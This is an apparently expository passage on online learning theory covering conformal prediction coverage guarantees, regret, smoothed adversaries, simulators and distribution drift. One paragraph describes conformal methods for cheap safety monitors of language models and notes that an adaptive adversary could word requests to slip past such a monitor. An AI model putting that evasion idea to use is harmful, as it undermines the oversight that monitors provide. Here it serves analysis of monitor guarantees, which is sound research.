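Perdomo and Recht defend this style of guarantee while accepting the criticism. They study defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005. The forecaster chooses each prediction to correct the errors made so far, without trying to foresee the next outcome.

Let S be the running total of past errors. The forecaster chooses a prediction whose error e cannot have the same sign as S, whatever the outcome. Then

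(S + e)² = S² + 2Se + e² ≤ S² + e².

If no error exceeds 1, S² is at most T after T rounds, so the average error is at most 1/√T. For yes/no events, the rule amounts to predicting that the last outcome will repeat. On a sequence that alternates between yes and no, it is wrong in nearly every round, yet its average prediction almost exactly matches the average outcome.

Applied to coverage, the same rule predicts the set of all possible outcomes whenever coverage so far is at or below the target, and the empty set otherwise. Perdomo and Recht show that its coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/T even though the forecaster never looks at an outcome. They conclude that it "has nothing to do with uncertainty quantification".

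They argue that the method is worthwhile because it can also meet much more demanding targets. When it combines N predictors of a yes/no event under squared loss, its total regret is at most (ln N)/2. For 1,000 predictors this is about 3.5, however long the run. A forecaster can also track coverage separately for each age group and each range of thresholds, for example. Listing everything some of the time and nothing the rest of the time then fails, because coverage is 100% in some threshold ranges and 0% in others.

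One threshold may not correct several totals at once, so the forecaster picks at random between two thresholds that are almost equal. The proof requires each outcome to come from a distribution that does not concentrate at a point. The distribution may change every round and depend on everything the forecaster has done, but an adversary can no longer choose the exact outcome. Unlike the trivial coverage guarantee, a meaningful one therefore needs a mild assumption about the data.

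### Why low regret does not give coverage

Regret bounds compare the learner with the best fixed threshold, so they seem to offer another way to rule out useless lists. The usual loss is the pinball loss. For a coverage target q, it is q times the gap between the true score and the threshold if the score is above the threshold, and (1 − q) times the gap if it is below. The fixed threshold with the lowest total loss covers about a fraction q of the cases. Adaptive conformal inference is closely related to online gradient descent on this loss, so one might expect low regret to imply the right coverage.

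Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show that it does not. Their counterexample has a coverage target of 50%:

| | Odd rounds | Even rounds |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Learner's threshold | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Learner's loss | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss of a fixed threshold of 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

No fixed threshold has an average loss below 0.125, so the learner's regret is negative. The learner's loss is lower because its threshold follows the scores up and down. But the threshold is just below the score in every round, so coverage is zero.

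Low regret implies roughly the right coverage if the scores are independent draws from one well-spread distribution and the threshold doesn't depend on the input. If the threshold may depend on the input, the counterexample works even for independent data. For example, half the patients could be of a type whose true score is always 0.5, and the other half of a type whose true score is always 1.

Swap regret closes this gap by comparing the learner with a version of itself that replaces every use of one threshold with another. In the counterexample, replacing 0.4 with 0.5 and 0.9 with 1.0 removes all the loss, so the swap regret is 0.05 per round. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret implies threshold-calibrated coverage, and vice versa. Threshold-calibrated coverage requires coverage to be close to the target among the rounds that used each threshold, so the trivial strategy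 fails.

The equivalence requires the true scores in those rounds to be well spread. If every score were exactly 0.5, any threshold would cover all of them or none. Each threshold also needs enough rounds of its own. A learner that divides 10,000 rounds evenly among 100 thresholds has only 100 rounds to check each one.

Overall coverage can also hide differences between groups. If a tenth of the patients have 50% coverage and the rest have 94.4%, the overall figure is still 90%. When groups do not overlap, an operator can run a separate copy of adaptive conformal inference for each one. For patients who can belong to several groups, such as women and people over 65, Ramalingam and colleagues analyse a learner that keeps one number per group. A patient's threshold is the sum of the numbers for their groups, and the learner updates those numbers after each result.

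The guarantee for overlapping groups is much weaker. With ten groups, a 90% target, a step size of 0.1, scores between 0 and 1, and a million rounds, the bound allows coverage in a group of 100,000 patients to differ from the target by up to 5.1 percentage points. For a group of 1,000 patients, it gives no guarantee. In the experiments, the numbers grew much more slowly than the bound allows.

### Gradient equilibrium

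If low regret does not explain why adaptive conformal inference works, some other property must. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, call this property gradient equilibrium. A learner reaches it when the average of its loss gradients, each taken at the parameter the learner was using at the time, approaches zero. For gradient descent with a constant step size η and parameter θ, the updates add up as before:

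average gradient = (θ(1) − θ(T+1)) / (ηT).

The average gradient therefore approaches zero whenever the parameter stays bounded. With the pinball loss, the gradient depends only on whether the system missed, so equilibrium means correct long-run coverage. With squared loss, the gradient is the prediction error, so equilibrium means that predictions are neither too high nor too low on average.

Neither gradient equilibrium nor low regret implies the other. Suppose the loss is always the distance of θ from zero. A learner whose parameter stays positive but approaches zero has vanishing regret, yet its gradient is 1 in every round. A learner that alternates between −1 and 1 has an average gradient near zero, but it loses 1 per round while the best fixed choice loses nothing.

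Angelopoulos and colleagues use the idea to remove bias from a fixed model's predictions. The layer adds an offset to each prediction, and after every outcome it moves the offset by η times the remaining error. If a hospital's model always underestimates stays by two days, the offset climbs towards two days. Suppose the model's errors never exceed 30 days, the offset starts at zero and η is 0.01. After 10,000 patients, the average bias of the corrected predictions is at most 0.3 days on any data sequence. The researchers also corrected predicted lengths of stay separately by patients' ethnicity and marital status, using data from a Boston hospital system.

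An unbiased forecast can still be useless for individual patients. If stays alternate between 2 and 10 days and the model always predicts 6, the bias is zero but every prediction is off by 4 days. To detect this, an operator would also have to track the size of the errors, or compare the layer's loss with that of a sensible alternative, as a regret bound does.

### When the misses happen

Long-run coverage also allows clusters of misses. With γ = 0.005, a run of about 1,800 covered cases raises the level from 0.1 to 1, and an adversary can then cause over 200 misses in a row. The telescoping proof limits these clusters to at most 202 excess misses over any interval, because the level can fall by at most 1 + 2γ. That is 2.0 percentage points over 10,000 rounds, but over 100 rounds the limit guarantees nothing, because it exceeds the number of rounds.

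Other methods aim for coverage over shorter time intervals. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) summarises two of them. Gibbs and Candès later ran several step sizes in parallel to obtain coverage on all intervals of a chosen length, under mild smoothness assumptions. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) extended the approach to intervals of every length at once, using learners each active for only a limited period.

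An operator might instead need a limit that holds after every round. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, gives the example of a factory that can correct one missed fault for every ten parts it inspects and cannot use future corrections early. The system can obey this limit on any data by listing every possible answer whenever another miss would break the limit. For a 10% target, the first nine lists must therefore contain every possible answer.

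Liu proves how much longer the lists must be in total, even with independent data and full knowledge of their distribution. If only the expected total at a known end date matters, the extra length grows as log T. It grows as T^(1/3) if the expected total must stay low at every point, and as √T if the total must stay low even at the worst point that actually occurs. Ignoring constants, these come to about 14, 100 and 1,000 units of list length over a million rounds, or at most 0.001 per round. Such a limit therefore adds little length in the long run, but it still permits clusters of misses, since 10,000 rounds without a miss build up an allowance of 1,000.

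*Online Conformal Prediction via Online Optimization* (Areces, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method with long-run coverage on any sequence and a stronger guarantee for well-behaved data. The method's threshold is a linear function of recent scores. If the correct threshold is also such a function, the chance of a miss in each round, given everything seen so far, approaches the target. Prediction sets that list everything or nothing cannot achieve this, because their chance of a miss in any round is either 0% or 100%.

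The choice of step size trades one guarantee against the other. A constant step gives the best long-run bound but keeps the threshold moving, while a step that shrinks as 1/t lets the threshold settle but makes the long-run bound vacuous. If the step shrinks as t^(−2/3), both errors fall as T^(−1/3), or about 1% after a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Areces and colleagues also designed a test on Texas electricity demand and fixed the design before the data existed. Their prediction sets were over 10% smaller than those of existing methods, and the results supported all 78 preregistered hypotheses.

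### Late, missing and wrong labels

All these guarantees depend on learning whether the system missed. In medicine, the answer may come weeks later or never.

Late answers are the easiest problem to handle. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that the system's level can overshoot because it keeps issuing lists before it sees the effect of earlier ones. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) shows that when answers arrive up to D rounds late, the terms in the bound that come from the size of a single step grow by a factor of D. In the worked example, a delay of 1,000 rounds raises the limit on excess misses from about 21 to about 920. This increase is reasonable because the system could miss in all of the first 1,000 rounds before any answer arrives. Over 100,000 rounds, the delay adds less than one percentage point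 to the limit on the miss rate.

If answers are missing at random, the system can give more weight to those it sees. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) divides the step size by the probability of observing the answer. A hospital that checks a random 10% of its cases would count each result ten times, which moves the level by the right amount on average but in larger jumps. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) obtains both long-run coverage and low regret when feedback is intermittent.

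Biased answers do more damage, because the layer controls the miss rate it records instead of the true one. If doctors report only half of all misses, a recorded rate of 10% means a true rate of 20%. If they report fewer than one miss in ten, the recorded rate can never reach 10%, and the level rises until the system lists nothing. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) proposes two defences against wrong reports. One uses known properties of the threshold to filter out suspect reports, and the other compensates for their effect. Both improved coverage in the paper's experiments.

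The system's lists can also determine which true answers it receives. A hospital may test only for the diagnoses on the list, so it learns the true one only if the list contains it. Yang and colleagues study this case against an adaptive adversary. They treat each possible threshold as an action in a bandit problem and use the fact that when a list omits the true answer, every shorter list would have omitted it too.

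Their stated bound on the miss rate does not limit that rate, because its remainder term contains the excess miss rate itself. Their loss function limits it more directly. For a 10% target, the loss is 0.91 for a miss and 0.19 for a covered case, ignoring a term for list length that vanishes over long runs. Listing everything always gives a loss of 0.19, so each miss adds 0.72 to the learner's regret against that option. Low regret therefore forces the miss rate towards zero, which is safe but makes the lists longer than a 10% target requires. In their experiments, the method controlled the miss rate with lists of moderate size.

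In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) consider an even harder case. In each round the system either issues a list or requests the true answer, but not both, so it never gets feedback on the lists it issues. They suggest that this describes safety monitoring of language models, where a monitor that is cheap to run handles most inputs and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model.

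The method requests the correct answer in a small random share of rounds and uses these answers to update exponential weights over a fixed set of thresholds. The reward for a covered case is higher when the threshold is tighter, and it is never below a chosen value β. Always listing every possible answer would give a reward of exactly β per round, so average coverage is at least β minus the average regret. With 100 thresholds and a million rounds, the system makes roughly 10,000 requests and the average regret is at most 5.3%. If β is 95%, expected coverage is at least 89.7%, counting each request as a miss.

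This guarantee assumes an oblivious adversary. Skalse and colleagues tested the method on safety prompts rewritten to be difficult, and it still controlled coverage. But the guarantee does not cover an adaptive adversary, such as someone who watches which requests the monitor lets through and words the next one accordingly.

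## Data models between independent and adversarial

A correction layer can have a guarantee for every data sequence because it adjusts only a few numbers. Neural networks form much richer classes, and an unrestricted adversary can make even thresholds on a line impossible to learn. To prove low regret for such classes, theorists restrict the data, but less than independence would. When the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the best possible regret over T rounds is about √(dT) for a class of VC dimension d, so this rate is a natural standard for the other data models.

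### Smoothed adversaries

A smoothed adversary chooses a probability distribution for each input, and chance then picks the input. The adversary may use everything that has happened so far, including the learner's past predictions, and it may choose any labels. But it cannot concentrate the inputs too sharply. For a fixed distribution μ, called the base measure, and a number σ between 0 and 1, every set A of inputs must satisfy

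probability that the next input falls in A ≤ μ(A)/σ.

If σ = 1, the inputs are independent draws from μ. If σ = 0.01, the adversary can make an event up to 100 times as likely as it is under μ. As σ approaches 0, the restriction disappears.

*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) traces the idea to Spielman and Teng's work on the simplex method, which solves optimisation problems quickly in practice but takes exponential time on rare, contrived inputs. Spielman and Teng let an adversary choose the input and then added slight random noise, such as measurement error. For example, a sensor reading between 0 and 1 with uniform noise of total width 0.01 has a σ of about 0.01 relative to the uniform distribution.

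This restriction defeats the interval-halving attack on thresholds. If μ is uniform, an interval of width w contains the next input with probability at most w/σ. After 20 halvings, the interval is about a millionth wide, so with σ = 0.01 it contains the next input with probability at most one in 10,000.

The learner can therefore run exponential weights over ten million evenly spaced thresholds. Every other threshold differs from one of these only on an interval of width at most 10^(−7), which contains the next input with probability at most one in 100,000. Over a million rounds, each such interval receives at most about 10 inputs on average, and almost certainly none receives more than 40. The regret against the ten million thresholds is at most 2,840, so the regret against all thresholds is at most about 2,880, or 0.29% per round, whereas an unrestricted adversary can force 50%.

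Haghtalab and colleagues prove a similar result for every class of finite VC dimension:

1. The learner makes a finite list of predictors. Every predictor in the class needs a stand-in on the list that disagrees with it only on a set of base measure at most ε. For VC dimension d, a list of (41/ε)^d predictors is enough.
2. The learner runs exponential weights over the list, with a regret of order √(dT ln(1/ε)).
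3. The adversary can raise the probability of a disagreement to at most ε/σ, so any given predictor and its stand-in disagree in at most εT/σ rounds on average.
4. The best predictor becomes clear only in hindsight, so the proof must limit the disagreements for all predictors at once.

The last step is difficult because an adaptive adversary can make inputs depend on one another. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by hiding the adversary's inputs among independent ones. Suppose the adversary wants a uniform draw from a region that contains 1% of the base measure μ. We can take 2,000 independent draws from μ and pick one at random from those that land in the region. The result has the distribution the adversary wanted, and the chance that no draw lands in the region is about two in a billion.

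Repeating this for a million rounds gives two billion independent draws. With probability 99.8%, they include every input the adversary produced. Extra inputs can only add disagreements, so the standard theory for independent data limits the disagreements on the adversary's inputs too.

The final regret is of order √(dT ln(T/(dσ))), plus a smaller term. Because σ appears only inside a logarithm, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 changes the bound only slightly.

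### When the learner does not know the base measure

The learner needs μ to make its list, but a developer rarely knows μ. Learning from independent data never requires knowing the distribution.

Knowing the base measure μ can greatly reduce a learner's mistakes. Suppose that before the game, an adversary flips 100 coins to choose labels and works out which 100 inputs the interval-halving attack would use with those labels. It then chooses the μ that gives each of these points a probability of 1%. With σ = 0.01, it can present any of the points with certainty, so it can carry out the attack for 100 rounds. A learner that does not know μ makes 50 mistakes on average. A learner that knows μ knows the 100 points, which thresholds can label in only 101 ways. If it predicts by majority vote among the labelings consistent with the labels seen so far, it makes at most 6 mistakes.

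The adversary can prolong the attack by presenting a new point only occasionally and a familiar one otherwise. Each new point then needs less base measure, so μ can contain more of them. Over a million rounds, the best strategy uses new points in about 1% of rounds and causes roughly 4,900 mistakes, whereas a learner given μ would make at most 13. The attack requires inputs with thousands of binary digits, but attacks on richer classes do not need such precision because those classes can label the same points in many more ways.

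The number of mistakes in this attack grows as √(T/σ). *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) proves the corresponding rate for larger classes. For every d, some class of VC dimension d forces regret of order √(dT/σ) on any learner that does not know μ, even when some member of the class is always right. Blanchard's algorithm, R-Cover, matches this rate up to logarithmic factors without knowing μ or σ. It builds its lists of predictors from past inputs, and the proof bounds how often a smoothed adversary can move to unexplored regions.

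Knowing μ helps even more when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose an input consists of 100 measurements, each with independent noise that gives it a σ of 0.01. The σ for the whole input is then 0.01^100, or 10^(−200). The bound for a learner that knows μ depends on σ only through ln(1/σ), which is about 460, while the other bound contains a factor of 10^100.

### An efficient algorithm, and the size of the class

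R-Cover and exponential weights both require far too much computation for large classes. In October 2026, Voitovych and colleagues gave the first efficient algorithm for smoothed data that allows any labels and does not need the base measure. It relies on a perfect training oracle, which Hazan and Koren proved is not enough against an unrestricted adversary. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner draws a fresh random number from a normal distribution for each past input.
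2. It treats that number as a bonus or penalty for predicting "yes" on that input.
3. It calls the oracle once to find the predictor with the best total, and uses that predictor for the next input.

The random numbers make the choice less sensitive to any single past label. The proof also uses the fact that two predictors that agreed on past inputs cannot disagree often on new ones, because the adversary runs out of unfamiliar regions to draw inputs from. The regret is about d√(T/σ), which is √d times the optimal rate. The algorithm does not need σ or T as input.

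For large networks, that factor of √d is enormous. The table shows how many rounds it takes at each rate to reach an average regret of 1% if the VC dimension is a billion and σ is 0.01. It leaves out constants and, except in the second row, logarithmic factors.

| Data and learner | Regret | Rounds needed | Time at 400 million requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | √(dT) | 10^13 | 68 years |
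| Smoothed, known base measure | √(dT ln(T/(dσ))) | 1.7 × 10^14 | 1,100 years |
| Smoothed, unknown base measure, best possible | √(dT/σ) | 10^15 | 6,800 years |
| Smoothed, unknown base measure, efficient algorithm | d√(T/σ) | 10^24 | 7 trillion years |

Smoothing therefore makes infinite classes learnable, but it does not make large classes quick to learn. Even independent inputs would take 68 years.

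The missing factors could change these figures considerably. Blanchard's lower bound, which has explicit constants, shows that a smoothed adversary can keep any learner's error rate above 1% for about 7 × 10^12 rounds, or 47 years, on the hardest class of this VC dimension. Real networks may be easier to learn than that class, but the proven bound for R-Cover contains a factor of (ln T)^(5/2), which is about 7,000 after 10^15 rounds.

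### Log loss and squared error

For yes/no mistakes, regret grows as √T whether or not the learner knows the base measure μ. For log loss, the growth rate depends on whether the learner knows μ. When it does, *Smoothed Analysis of Sequential Probability Assignment* (2023) gives an optimal regret of order d log(T/σ).

In November 2026, Liu and Roy proved in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* that a learner that doesn't know the base measure can face regret of order √(dT/σ), where d is a version of the VC dimension for predictors that output probabilities. This lower bound holds even if the adversary is oblivious and the labels follow the probabilities given by some member of the class. Their algorithms achieve the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the labels meet that condition.

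If d = 100 and σ = 0.01, the formulas give a total regret of about 1,800 nats after a million rounds when the learner is given μ, and about 100,000 when it isn't. After 100 million rounds, the figures are about 2,300 and one million. By then, regret has almost stopped growing for the learner given μ, but it still averages 0.01 nats per round for the other.

Chen and Yu (2026), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses*, find a similar effect for squared error. When μ is unknown, the best regret for linear predictors with at least two inputs is about √((1/σ − 1)dT). With independent inputs, σ is 1 and the regret grows only as log T. For any fixed σ below 1, it grows as √T, so even a small departure from independence eventually matters. Chen and Yu's algorithm shows what is possible in principle, but it is impractical to run because it would track about 10^3,301 strategies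 for 1,000 rounds.

### Which families of distributions allow learning

A more general model lets the adversary choose each input's distribution from any fixed family. The inputs are independent if the family has only one member, and the adversary is unrestricted if the family contains all distributions. In *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, Moïse Blanchard and Samory Kpotufe ask which combinations of family and comparison class allow a learner's average regret to approach zero.

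The disagreement region of two predictors is the set of inputs they label differently. An adversary can exploit a learner's uncertainty between the two only by producing inputs in that region, so the answer depends on how much probability the distributions in the family can place there.

Blanchard and Kpotufe consider trees like those that define the Littlestone dimension. For a given tolerance ε, each node holds a disagreement region to which some distribution in the family assigns probability at least ε. A class of finite VC dimension can be learned against an oblivious adversary exactly when the depth of these trees is limited for every ε. The condition for adaptive adversaries is more complicated, and they can defeat learners in some settings where oblivious adversaries cannot.

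For linear predictors, the same condition determines learnability against both kinds of adversary. A linear predictor projects the inputs onto a line and applies a threshold, and the family is learnable exactly when thresholds are learnable in every direction. Blanchard and Kpotufe also show that one algorithm succeeds for every learnable family without prior knowledge of the family. These results apply to the last layer of a neural network when the earlier layers stay frozen.

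An operator might instead want a family of distributions that makes every class of finite VC dimension learnable. In *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026) show that the families that do this are exactly those satisfying a condition they call generalized smoothness. The condition requires a base measure μ and a function ρ such that every distribution in the family gives each set A a probability of at most ρ(μ(A)), where ρ(μ(A)) approaches zero as μ(A) does.

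Ordinary smoothed adversaries have ρ(z) = z/σ. The choice ρ(z) = √z also works, although no value of σ describes it. It lets the adversary raise an event's probability from a base of one in a million to one in a thousand, or from one in a trillion to one in a million. The factor of increase grows without limit as the base probability shrinks, but very rare events remain rare.

Blanchard and colleagues also give an equivalent condition based on the fragmentation number N(ε), the largest number of non-overlapping regions that can each receive probability at least ε from some distribution in the family. A family satisfies generalized smoothness exactly when N(ε) is finite for every ε. For a smoothed adversary with σ = 0.01, any region that receives at least 10% of the probability must have a base measure of at least 0.1%, so N(0.1) is at most 1,000.

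A family fails the test if, for example, users can keep moving to new subjects indefinitely and each new subject can make up 10% of requests. An adversary could order these subjects and carry out the halving attack on them instead of on points, which would cause mistakes in about 5% of rounds for as long as the game lasted.

The theorem also shows that no weaker condition is enough for learning every threshold-like class. Any family that lets learners do this must satisfy generalized smoothness, even if learning only requires that average error approach zero when some predictor is always right. Every class of finite VC dimension then has an explicit regret bound. A particular class may need less; a finite class, for example, needs no restriction on the data.

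If the learner knows the family, its regret is at most of order √(dT ln(T × N(ε))) + εT, for the best choice of ε. Without this knowledge, Blanchard and colleagues' algorithms still work, but their bounds grow with a power of N(ε) instead of its logarithm.

### Independent inputs with adversarial labels

Another model draws the inputs independently from one distribution, which the learner does not know, and gives the adversary full control of the labels. The adversary sees each input and the whole history before it chooses the label. An example is a steady stream of similar loan applications under rules that keep changing.

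In *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, Buzaglo and Hazan (2026) show that a learner can achieve regret of about √(dT) in this setting with at most one call to a training oracle per round. They use random numbers in nearly the same way as Voitovych and colleagues. Their result answers a question that Lazaric and Munos posed in 2012. The best earlier efficient algorithm had regret of order T^(3/4) when labels could react to the learner. Ignoring constants and the size of the class, reaching an average regret of 1% takes 100 million rounds at the earlier rate and 10,000 at the new one.

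The logarithmic factors are large, however. For N predictors and T rounds, the full bound is of order √(T ln N) × (ln T)², and (ln T)² is about 190 after a million rounds. With 1,000 predictors and a leading constant of 1, the formula gives a regret of about 500,000, compared with 1,860 for exponential weights. The new algorithm is therefore useful mainly for classes that are too large to list, and its guarantee takes many more rounds to become meaningful than that of exponential weights.

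### Arbitrary dependence with a simulator

Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, allow inputs to depend on one another in any way, but assume the learner has access to a simulator, a program that generates artificial input sequences resembling the real ones. For example, a language model is a simulator of text, and physicists have simulators for many natural processes.

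In this model, nature draws the whole input sequence before the game starts and a fixed function determines the labels, so neither can depend on what the learner does. Voitovych and colleagues justify the fixed labeling function by treating the truth as a fixed property of the world. That is reasonable for forecasting tomorrow's weather, but not for detecting fraud when fraudsters study the filter and adapt to it.

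The guarantee depends on what the simulator can do. A conditional simulator accepts the inputs so far and generates a possible continuation, as a language model does with a prompt. With such a simulator, the learner predicts as follows:

1. It generates many possible continuations of the input sequence and gives the imaginary inputs coin-flip labels.
2. For each possible label of the current input, it uses a training oracle to find the predictor that best fits the past, that label and the imaginary future.
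3. It compares the results for the two labels and sets its probability of predicting "yes" accordingly.

The regret is at most of order

√(dT(1 + KL)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution of the whole sequence and the simulator's. The bound holds for any fixed labelling function, even one outside the comparison class. With a perfect simulator, KL is zero and the rate is the same as for independent inputs.

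An imperfect simulator can make this guarantee useless because the divergence usually adds up over the rounds. If it grows by 0.01 per round, KL is 10,000 after a million rounds, and for d = 100 the bound reaches one million, which is vacuous because it equals the number of rounds. Running the system longer does not help, because KL keeps growing in proportion to T. To bring the bound down to 2% over a million rounds, the simulator's divergence could be at most about three millionths per round. Voitovych and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(T × KL), so a better algorithm could not remove this problem in general.

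Other simulators can only generate complete sequences from the beginning. If the simulator is perfect and some predictor in the class is always right, T simulated sequences are enough for a regret of about d log T. But if the simulator is imperfect, the learner needs a very large number of sequences. With KL = 1 and a million simulated sequences per round, one term of the bound still allows errors in about 5% of rounds. A matching lower bound shows that this term is necessary.

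If no predictor in the class is right on every possible input, such a simulator may be useless. Voitovych and colleagues prove that for thresholds, even with a perfect simulator, no finite number of complete sequences can prevent regret proportional to T.

For example, suppose nature picks one of a vast number of tiny intervals at random and carries out the halving attack inside it, with coin-flip labels fixed in advance for every interval. The simulated sequences almost certainly come from other intervals, so the learner can't use them to infer the labels in the real one, and it errs half the time. One threshold still fits all the labels in the real interval, so the regret is T/2. A conditional simulator would solve the problem, because the learner could use it to find where the next input will fall and infer the current label from that.

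The developer does not always need an accurate model of the particular process. Voitovych and colleagues construct one simulator for a family of physical systems in which each state is a linear function of the previous one plus random noise. They also describe a universal simulator for every process that a computer can generate within a given time limit, so the learner needs to know only that limit about the process. However, some predictor in the class must always be right, and the computing time grows exponentially with the VC dimension.

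### Slow drift and moving targets

Data may also change gradually. Mohri and Muñoz Medina limit the change in distribution from one round to the next. Another approach leaves the data unrestricted and changes the benchmark, because a single fixed predictor may be a poor standard when the best predictor changes. Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of predictors:

Dynamic regret = (the learner's total loss) − (the total loss of a sequence of predictors, one for each round)

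If the sequence of predictors could change freely, it could predict every coin flip correctly, and no learner could do as well. The bounds therefore depend on how much the sequence changes. For a finite class, this can be measured by the number of switches. For predictors with continuous weights, *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) uses the total distance the weights move between rounds.

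In the earlier fraud example, using filter A until the fraudsters change their methods and filter B afterwards would give 3,500 errors. There are about nine million ways to start with one of the ten filters and switch once to another during the 100,000 transactions. Exponential weights run with each of these sequences as a predictor has regret of at most about 895 errors, so its expected total is at most about 4,395. Ordinary exponential weights over the ten filters makes about 7,700 errors. Allowing up to 100 switches raises the regret bound to about 7,200 errors, or 7.2% of transactions.

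*Minimax-Optimal Predictive Flow Matching under Distribution Drift* (2026) traces the problem of following a changing best predictor to Herbster and Warmuth in 1998. Their method keeps one weight per predictor, so the learner does not have to track millions of sequences. It redistributes a small share of the total weight every round, which lets a predictor that has done badly recover quickly. *Polyhedral Instability Governs Regret in Online Learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a different online problem, where regret grows with the square root of the number of stable phases in the data.

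Dynamic regret is at least as hard to control as ordinary regret, because the permitted benchmark sequences include those that never change. A moving benchmark therefore does not make an unlearnable class learnable. A bound on dynamic regret also limits only the loss, and does not guarantee that the learner has found the current best weights.

The training method affects how quickly a network adapts to a change in the data. Developers often use momentum, which averages recent gradients to reduce noise. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) shows that the old gradients in this average delay the learner's response to a shift, and that more momentum lengthens the delay.

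### Forecasts of future inputs

Operators can sometimes forecast the inputs even when they cannot forecast the labels. *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression* (Raman, Xie and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a system that predicts a building's energy use. The system has weather forecasts and occupancy schedules, but not the amount of energy people will use.

A learner that knows all the inputs in advance can easily learn thresholds and functions of one variable whose total rise and fall is at most V. Its regret on these functions is only about √(VT), whereas an adversary can prevent any learner from doing well on them if the inputs aren't known in advance.

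Raman and colleagues extend this to imperfect forecasts. Let R(T) be the regret when the learner knows the inputs, and let M be the number of times the forecast of the next input is wrong. Their learner has a regret of about

M × R(T/M) + √T × log T.

This is roughly the regret from starting again after each wrong forecast. If R(T) is √(dT), the first term is √(dMT). With d = 1 and a million rounds, 100 wrong forecasts contribute about 1% per round and 10,000 contribute about 10%. The second term adds another 1.4%.

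Forecasts of continuous quantities are almost never exactly right, so this rule would count nearly every weather forecast as wrong. A second version counts only errors larger than a chosen distance, but it requires predictors whose outputs change gradually with the input. If the forecasts are useless, the learner still does about as well as the best method for unrestricted data, though this guarantees nothing when the class is unlearnable.

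### The models compared

The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension or a similar measure, and N is the number of predictors in a finite class.

| Data model | Restriction | Permitted labels | Regret | What the learner must know or have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs, adversarial labels | Inputs are independent draws from one distribution | Any, including labels that react to the learner | √(dT) | Nothing about the distribution |
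| Smoothed, known base measure | No event is more than 1/σ times as likely as under μ | Any, including labels that react | √(dT ln(T/(dσ))) | The base measure μ |
| Smoothed, unknown base measure | Same as above | Any, including labels that react | √(dT/σ), or d√(T/σ) with one oracle call per round | Neither μ nor σ |
| Generalized smooth family | N(ε) is finite for every ε | Any, including labels that react | √(dT ln(T × N(ε))) + εT | The family of distributions |
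| Conditional simulator | Inputs do not react to the learner | Any function fixed in advance | √(dT(1 + KL)) | A simulator that can continue any history |
| Simulator of complete sequences | Inputs do not react to the learner | A function in the comparison class, fixed in advance | d log T if the simulator is perfect | About T simulated sequences |
| Moving target | The benchmark has at most k stable phases | Any, including labels that react | √(kT log(NT)) | A finite list of predictors and a limit on k |
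| Forecast inputs | At most M forecasts are wrong | Any sequence fixed in advance | √(dMT) + √T log T | Forecasts of the inputs |

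## Which data model fits which deployment

To use one of these theorems, an operator has to decide which restriction holds for the system's data. Four questions narrow the choice:

1. **Do the inputs react to the system?** If earlier outputs change what people send next, the guarantees for simulators and forecast inputs no longer apply.
2. **Do the correct labels react?** The theorems for smoothed inputs allow this, but those for simulators need a labelling rule fixed in advance.
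3. **How fast does the population change?** This determines how much past data is still useful and how soon a certificate expires.
4. **Can anyone check the assumption from logs?** If not, the certificate rests on someone's judgment.

Four deployments give very different answers.

| Deployment | Inputs react? | Labels react? | Speed of change | Checkable? | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
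| Frozen chat model with a changing public | Slightly | Rarely | Slow trend, fast weekly cycle | Partly | Slow drift between weekly averages |
| Abuse filter facing people who search for its failures | Yes, deliberately | No | As fast as attackers can write | No | Unrestricted adversary, with a small comparison class |
| Coding assistant trained on users' reactions | Increasingly | Yes | Can change with every new version | Only with experiments | Smoothed inputs with reacting labels |
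| Network reading physical sensors | Only if it affects the machine | No | Slow, except after repairs | Mostly | Conditional simulator |

### How quickly chatbot use changes

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) sampled about 1,000 conversations a day with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024 and used a language model to classify each by purpose. Simple lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, and website navigation fell from 5.3% to 1.7%. More complex research and text generation both grew. The combined share of lookups and navigation fell by 16.8 percentage points in six months, or about 0.1 points a day.

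The same study followed about 12,000 users and found that their habits barely changed. Most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently from the start. For the first question, a changing mix of users counts as drift, whereas existing users adapting to the chatbot would count as a reaction to it. But the study measured only coarse features, so it could have missed subtler reactions, such as growing trust in the answers.

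OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. But the number of kinds tried is a running total, so it would also rise for someone with varied but unchanging habits.

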